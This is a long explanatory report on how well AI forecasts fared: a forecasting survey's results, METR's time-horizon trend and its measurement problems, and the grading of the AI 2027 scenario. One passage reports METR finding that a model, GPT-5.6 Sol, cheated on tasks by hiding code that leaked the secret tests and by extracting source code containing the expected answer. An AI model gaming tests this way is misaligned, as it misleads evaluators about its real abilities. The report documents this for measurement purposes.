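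The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 24% on the test. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. Combining early and late answers gave a forecast closer to the result than either. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had already reached 71.7%, so people who answered after the announcement had much less room for error than is apparent from the table.

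Forecasts were most clearly wrong on Cybench, where they were too low. Some forecasters had gone by how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On RE-Bench, a few forecasters aimed too high, predicting scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8. AI had already passed the median human expert on that benchmark when AI Digest published its update *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) in May.

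### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The other half of the survey covered events outside benchmarks. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| Question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
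| Model autonomy risk rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises from medium to high | 40% | None; OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is

((0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²) ÷ 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) ÷ 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Nearly two-thirds of the penalty comes from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without it, the score would be 0.14. Many forecasters had argued that AI wouldn't invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and they underestimated that.

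Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, especially when one company decides all the answers. Real events like these are also difficult to forecast because a forecaster has to predict both what a model can do and how the company will classify it, and the company can abolish the classification before the year is over.

The biggest surprise was revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A few forecasters may have predicted revenue for the whole year instead, but of the 33 who explained their reasoning, only two clearly did.

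Much of the error came from the starting point. The survey gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, which splits into two parts:

30.4 ÷ 16 = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40.

The median forecast was off because it started from an outdated revenue figure and implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4 over the year, when it multiplied by 4.75. Roughly half of the error would have disappeared if the forecasters had known how much the companies were already earning.

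The forecasters overestimated public concern. The median forecaster thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, barely up from 0.4% a year earlier. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to get much more attention. These forecasters follow AI closely and may have assumed that other people would soon do the same.

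### Cotra's review of her own answers

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, came third of the 421 forecasters. But in a review in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she said she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she had submitted her answer about a week before the o3 announcement.

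Cotra first thought she had misread "annualised" as total revenue for 2025. That total was about $17 billion, almost exactly her figure, so this explanation would have made her forecast look correct. She then realised that she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected, so the misunderstanding hadn't affected her answer. Her review is more useful than most self-assessments because she had recorded the forecasts in advance and looked for the reason behind a miss.

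For 2026, Cotra added five practical tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August, she judged that AI had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved the olympiad's hardest problem, both from the easier group. But she found no documented case of an agent organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and two AI models she used to help with the scoring gave conflicting answers about whether it had probably happened somewhere. Organising a wedding for 100 guests, from the harder group, was still far off, and she expected poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles.

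Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. That figure may be too high, because she scored the forecasts five months before the deadline, when only early successes could count. She also acknowledged that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

### Did people who expected AI sooner forecast better?

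Experts in the 2022 tournament expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did and gave all four test results a higher probability. Superforecasters have since changed their views. In spring 2026, they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than experts did, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

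The advantage disappeared in the 2025 survey. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines that can do every task by 2030 with people who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. The difference is tiny compared with the leaderboard's range of about −6 to 2, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.39).

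One reason is that a forecaster's date for general AI depends on more than her benchmark forecasts. Two people can agree that AI will score 80% on a software test next year and disagree by decades about when it will replace programmers, because they disagree about what the test leaves out. A good record on benchmarks is therefore little evidence for either person's long-range date. The survey also compared early and late dates within a group where nine in ten expected general AI by 2040, so it couldn't test the much later dates common among AI researchers.

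The evidence fits the simpler explanation that forecasters with the earliest dates look most accurate, whatever their reasons, when progress is faster than almost everyone expects. Once most forecasters have moved their dates earlier, expecting AI soon is no longer an advantage. Dillon's earlier check of Metaculus questions found weak signs that users had overestimated how many AI developments would happen by the deadlines.

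### Why real-world effects were harder to forecast

Forecasters in the 2025 survey could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about a third did.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

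The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because everyone answering a question faces the same outcome, so a single unexpected model release can make most of the ranges wrong at once. But the ranges for revenue were clearly too narrow.

Epoch AI attributes this to forecasters having better data on benchmarks than on revenue. Every major model release adds another score, while AI companies publish their revenue irregularly and journalists often have to piece it together from leaks. The outdated starting figure supports this explanation. The error in a benchmark forecast is also limited because most scores can't exceed 100%, whereas revenue has no ceiling.

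More people also influence real-world results. A benchmark score depends mainly on a few companies that are often trying to raise it. Revenue depends on prices and millions of customers, and public concern depends on whatever else is in the news. The forecasters were wrong in opposite directions on revenue and public concern, so no single correction, such as assuming the world always reacts slowly to AI, would have fixed both.

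The revenue result counts against the common view that AI gets better at tests much faster than it becomes useful. Companies and consumers paid nearly five times as much for AI at the end of 2025 as they had a year earlier, which surprised even a group that expected rapid progress. But these customers were paying for many kinds of help, including chatbots that answer one question at a time and coding tools whose work a programmer checks. Even when they pay for an agent, the subscription counts towards revenue no matter how closely they supervise it.

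## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which neither revenue nor a percentage score on a test shows. It reports each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. This puts models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale, so forecasters can extend the trend between them.

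### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. A person needs 1 to 30 seconds for 66 of them, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench.

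Professionals with about five years of experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated how long those would take.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Longer tasks have lower success rates, and METR describes the decline by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

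P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fit finds the two other numbers, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, β(ln h − ln t) has to equal ln 4, which gives

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β).

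A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 would have these chances:

| Human time for the task | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI succeeds | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

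In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explains that a time horizon refers to the human labour an AI can replace, and that the AI usually works much faster than a person. So a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for an hour. Likewise, an agent that runs a shop for four months doesn't have a four-month horizon, because most of what it does in that time is a series of short jobs.

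The human times also come from people who were new to the code they worked on. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5–18 times as long to fix problems as the software's maintainers did, and the AI results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A manager who knows her shop well is like the maintainers, so a task that takes her an hour may count as several hours on METR's scale.

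### The forecast from 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

METR extended the trend to forecast a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. It said AI could then automate many month-long software tasks, but only if the results carried over to real work. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback or those that required them to seek out information they hadn't been given, but their performance on these tasks was improving about as fast as on tidier ones. This gives some support for assuming that the horizon doubles at the same rate on other work,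 but much less for assuming that it is the same length.

Part of what improved was the ability to stop repeating actions that didn't work. An early version of GPT-4 kept repeating such an action in 12 of the 31 failures the researchers examined, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures.

Progress already showed signs of speeding up. The o3 model lay clearly above the trend line, and a fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. The researchers mentioned this but kept the long-run rate as their main estimate.

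### How new tasks changed the trend

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks, so in January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger suite called Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or an AI could easily cheat on them. It then measured 14 models again.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
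|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

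The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR kept the old figures for models from before 2023. Among later models, the new tasks lowered the time horizons of the earlier ones and raised those of the most recent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The steeper trend would have led a forecaster who used the rate since 2023 to cut her estimate of the doubling time by a fifth, without seeing any new AI model.

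METR's scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

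This weakens the 89-day figure. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite, so some of the growth since 2024 happened where the scale is nearly flat. That flatness can't explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a horizon of an hour.

### Testing the trend on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. Starting from Sonnet's 60 minutes, the original doubling time predicts a horizon of

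60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Doubling time | Models used to estimate it | Predicted horizon on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to spring 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to November 2025 | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to November 2025 | 15 hours |

The 2025 forecast of the horizon was too low by a factor of nearly four, and it lies below the whole interval. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days, it would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, about 24 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reached that length 13 months early, an error of 53% of the lead time. Even if the true horizon was only 5.3 hours, it came five months earlier than forecast. Early in 2026, METR corrected a modelling error. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, too little to change the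 result.

The 89-day doubling time came much closer, but METR estimated it from models released up to November 2025, so the data already included most of the progress it was supposed to predict. Only the ten weeks or so between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are out of sample. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a 207-day doubling time predicts about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and an 89-day doubling time predicts about 9.5 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 contains both. The test is good evidence that progress in 2025 was faster than the long-run trend, but almost no evidence that the 89-day rate will last.

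### Forecasts that were too fast and then too slow

Some people had expected even faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) described arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress that year, under which AI might have reached an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 before that, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

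Six months later, the forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a five-hour horizon, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Her median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because the trend might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

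The estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, came within weeks of Cotra's forecast. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt "much too conservative" and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She considered the estimate very noisy, so she also drew on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

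Her change of mind was reasonable, but the time horizon alone didn't require such a large one. With 329 days left in the year, a 12-hour horizon that kept doubling at the old rate of every 207 days would reach 36 hours by the end of December, which is inside her original range. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach about 156 hours. To reach 100 hours, it would have to double about every 108 days. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the old rate would lead to only 16 hours.

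An informal poll of METR's staff covered the same year-end horizon, on the condition that METR would still be reporting something comparable. Without that condition, a forecast can fail just because the horizon can no longer be measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted 80% horizons for 2026, and AI had nearly reached its figures by May, when the best model measured, Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

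*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, predicted that growth in task length would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Companies couldn't keep increasing that spending as quickly once it made up a large share of all computing costs. METR's measurements became too imprecise to show whether the predicted slowdown happened.

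### Past the end of the scale

A logistic curve gives a good estimate of a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails a good number of tasks longer than that horizon. Few such tasks remained for Opus 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

The shortage of tasks was a problem earlier too. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's measured horizon noticeably. Many of these tasks were hacking challenges and machine learning problems, which AI companies were training their models to do for commercial reasons. Progress on them may therefore overstate progress on work that companies focus on less in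 training.

Human times are another weak point. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, treating all human times as uncertain. A systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

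But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the line moves up without getting steeper. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length. That could happen if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

By June, cheating had become a larger source of uncertainty than the time humans take to complete tasks. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing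 the expected answer.

The model's horizon ranged from about 11 to 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts. Counting a cheat as a success raises the horizon, and counting it as a failure lowers it, even though the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days and 2.6 years if it doubles every 207 days. Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours and her revised forecast of 100 hours both fall within this range.

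METR has since changed what it tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

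Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A time horizon covers only tasks with a clear test of success, and much of a manager's work has no such test.

The new tasks also complicate the scoring of older forecasts. In January, switching suites raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, although the model hadn't changed. A score for Cotra's forecast based on the November suite would partly reflect the difference between the suites, and she would have had to say in advance whether that was acceptable.

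Some forecasters estimate horizons indirectly. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and among the models METR had measured, a rise of about five points on that index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes how Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The article rejects such estimates because agents' 80% horizons on real tasks inside Google and OpenAI appear to be only about 9 and 16 minutes. Even as an estimate of test performance, Todd's figure assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon holds beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

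METR's redacted *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If five points on the index still corresponded to one doubling, those models' time horizons would now be doubling almost twice as fast, but nobody has measured enough long tasks to confirm this.

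### How the doubling time sets the date

Suppose the best 50% horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026. To reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, it would have to grow 125-fold, which is about 7 doublings. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working week, month and year at each of METR's growth rates.

| Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.3 years | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
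| 131 days | 0.5 years | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 207 days | 0.7 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

AI agents would reach a year-long horizon at the end of 2027 at the fastest rate and in early 2030 at the slowest. Even at the slowest rate, they would reach a month-long horizon by early 2028, earlier than the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues forecast. The slowest rate is the one Kwa and colleagues used, but the starting point here is higher because the models of 2025 and early 2026 improved faster than their trend line.

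The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would make the true starting horizon 2.3 times shorter than 16 hours. That would make every date later by 1.2 doublings, or three and a half to eight months. The choice of doubling time has a larger effect, changing the date of a year-long horizon by more than two years. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about 2.3 doublings, or 7 to 16 months.

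None of the three rates is a safe choice. The 207-day rate failed its first real test. The 89-day rate relies on about two years of models, and under Farmer and Lafond's error formula, a period that short gives little information about a long-run rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the same week-, month- and year-long tasks, and repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different random selections of models to get a range of dates. It acknowledges that these ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. It also presents them as the dates implied by a continuing trend, not as a forecast of when AI will replace products.

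It's also unclear what a year-long horizon would mean. Cotra argues that very few tasks are inherently a year long. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people, but most large software projects are made up of jobs that take a few weeks each and that a team does in parallel. If large projects could be completely divided this way, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, and its measured horizon would jump.

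Cotra doubts that long projects can be divided so neatly, because people working on one benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing six months of work so that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. A colleague suggested measuring difficulty by the time a large team needs, since this grows more slowly than one person's working time once a project can be divided. Extending METR's line to 2,000 hours ignores the possibility of dividing the work, so the dates in the last column could be too late as well as too early.

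### From a 50% chance to reliable work

No shop owner would hand over her ordering to an agent that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into horizons at higher success rates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains, and that one failure ruins the task. Success then declines with length like the amount of a radioactive substance over time:

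P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

A task as long as the 50% horizon h succeeds half the time, one twice as long a quarter of the time, and one three times as long an eighth. Setting the probability to p and solving for t gives

p horizon = h × log₂(1/p).

Log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model. Published measurements can be used to check this. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and use METR's original suite.

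| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | about 4 hours |

Ord's model is too optimistic in all three cases, and the ratio of 4–6 that Kwa and colleagues found across many AI models also suggests that it is. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Agents fail some short tasks because they lack a particular skill and complete some long ones because the work suits them, so success rates fall more gradually with length than a constant failure rate implies. Ord's model also doesn't account for recovery from mistakes, one of the abilities that improved most between GPT-4 and o1.

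The gap grows at higher success rates. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's formula and METR's logistic curve, with the β of 0.86 from the earlier example, give these horizons:

| Success rate | Ord's model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The 99% figures are extrapolations. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring one would require hundreds of varied tasks of each length, nearly all of them free of faults. If mistakes in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

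The choice of curve makes a large difference to long runs of routine work. Suppose that ordering a shop's stock takes a manager ten minutes a day, or about 30 hours over six months, and that each order is as hard for AI as a software task of the same length. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon gets through all six months without a failure

2^(−30/12) ≈ 18%

of the time. The logistic curve gives it a 97.5% chance of getting any single order right. If the orders succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting all 180 right is

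0.975^180 ≈ 1%.

It is probably too harsh to assume that the agent's success on each order is independent of its success on the others. A shop's orders resemble one another, so an agent that gets the first twenty right will probably get most of the rest right, at least until a supplier changes its catalogue.

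## The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario is a month-by-month story with predictions about AI agents, coding, revenue, computing power and politics, whereas METR's trend tracks a single measure. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. OpenBrain fully automates programming around the beginning of 2027, and by the end of that year AI is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.

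### What the scenario predicted

In the scenario, companies advertise the first agents in mid-2025 as personal assistants that order food or add up a budget spreadsheet. The agents ask users to confirm purchases, and few people adopt them. Coding agents do better. They take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack, make large code changes on their own and sometimes save days of work. They are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies still find uses for them.

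The AI Futures Project judged most of this correct when it graded the scenario in February 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to attract users. By September, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. The detail about chat programs was less accurate, since programmers didn't use agents that way especially often. These were good predictions, but phrases such as "many companies" are vague enough to leave a grader a lot of freedom. The predictions also describe agents that check in with people, so grading them can't show whether an agent could work for months without intervention.

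The predictions with numbers are easier to check:

| Subject | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| Computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, but probably no training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
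| How much AI speeds up AI software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start |

For 2026, the scenario has the leading company reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion.

### From a prediction to a pace

For a dated event, the pace multiplier is a ratio of two waiting times:

pace = time in the scenario ÷ actual time.

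AI 2027 predicted that the $500 billion valuation would come two to three months after the beginning of April 2025. It took six to seven months, so progress was about 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as predicted. One of the graders gave the project's own figure as 44% in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

SWE-bench needs one more step, because the best score in mid-2025 was still below the predicted 85%. The question is how far through the predicted rise AI had got by then. If the scenario's score climbs in a straight line, the answer is

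(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 = 0.19.

AI had made 19% of the predicted progress in the time allowed, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace. By the end of the year, the best score had reached 80.9%. That was about two-thirds of the predicted rise, but it took three times the time allowed, so the pace was only slightly higher, at 0.23.

### The February 2026 grade

The project's main estimate was that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. This came from combining the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combining the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Without grouping by category, the mean pace across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%.

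The gap arises because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, where the scenario had done well. If those seven were exactly on schedule on average, the other eight must have averaged

(15 × 0.75 − 7) ÷ 8 = 0.53.

The authors preferred the lower figure because they are less sure about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much there will be. That reason is sensible, and it makes it less likely that they picked the average for being the most flattering.

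Their grade for AI's uplift to research, the factor by which AI speeds up the work, is harder to interpret. In April 2025, they overestimated the uplift that already existed. They lowered their estimate after METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the forecast had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 over some period, and a later estimate found that it had actually risen from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift would be behind schedule but growing by the predicted amount. Its pace against the original forecast would still be zero, because it had only just reached the scenario's starting point. In a reply to a reader, an AI Futures Project author wrote that the method "arguably" graded the forecast too harshly.

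### One result, two grades

The February review gives two paces for METR's 80% time horizon, 0.66 and 1.04, because it compares the same METR measurements with different predictions.

The authors built a computer model that generated many possible futures. The prediction they now consider correct is a central path among the futures in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. But the graph they shared in April 2025 contained an error, and its curve rose faster than that path. AI progressed a third more slowly than the graph's curve and slightly faster than the corrected path.

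A strict grader would use 0.66, because the faulty curve was the one readers saw. The corrected curve is a better guide to when coding will be automated, because the faulty one didn't follow from AI 2027's assumptions.

Even the corrected path will be hard to match. On that path, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The best model METR had measured by May had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Reaching 120 hours would take 4.9 doublings, or one roughly every 50 days, while METR's shortest estimate of the doubling time for 50% horizons was 89 days. A similar path drawn with the authors' newer model puts the horizon at about a working year by the same date. The two figures differ about 17-fold, which shows how little anyone knows about the horizon that automated coding requires.

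### The August 2026 grade

Six months later, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. Some of the rise reflects real events. According to the grader's reply on Second Thoughts, OpenAI's valuation had caught up with the scenario and revenue was further ahead than in February.

The project also changed what it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction, which had missed, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It didn't grade the prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. It estimated uplift separately for publicly available AI and for AI that companies keep to themselves.

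Removing the SWE-bench result raises the average, while removing computing predictions that were mostly on schedule probably lowers it, so the net effect is unclear. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the result less useful as a track record, because a prediction that failed in 2025 is still a failure. Since the set of predictions changed, the rise from 65% to 70–90% can't all be counted as faster progress.

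AI 2027 was most wrong about public attention to AI. The survey it used to measure this showed no increase. The forecasters wondered whether they should have picked another survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. It may have been, but people who work on AI are badly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it. Public attention also has little to do with how soon AI can write software, so it probably shouldn't count toward the pace of progress used to predict when coding will be automated.

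The story itself had mixed results in 2026. The authors thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up very well. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss, because the Chinese government doesn't appear to have merged the country's AI projects. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the seven months the project now calculates.

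### From a pace to a date

The authors' milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They calculate its date by stretching the time that the scenario allows:

date = start + (milestone − start) ÷ pace.

A footnote in the August update sets the start at 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, and the milestone at 2027.0. At a pace of 75%, this gives

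2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2027.58,

or about the beginning of August 2027, which the authors call mid-2027. At 60% it gives 2028.17, or early 2028.

The choice of milestone matters. The superhuman coder of March 2027 is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger, and anyone who uses that date instead gets later results:

| Pace | Milestone at the start of 2027 | Milestone at the start of March 2027 |
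|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 |

At the slower paces, two months in the scenario take about three months. The graphing error has a larger effect. If the milestone is set at the start of 2027, a pace of 0.66 moves it to November 2027 and a pace of 1.04 moves it to December 2026.

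### How the authors' own dates moved

The scenario did not present its authors' median dates. When it appeared, their model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030. Their dates moved later during 2025. Around the end of the year, Lifland expected the Automated Coder in early 2032, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expected it in late 2029.

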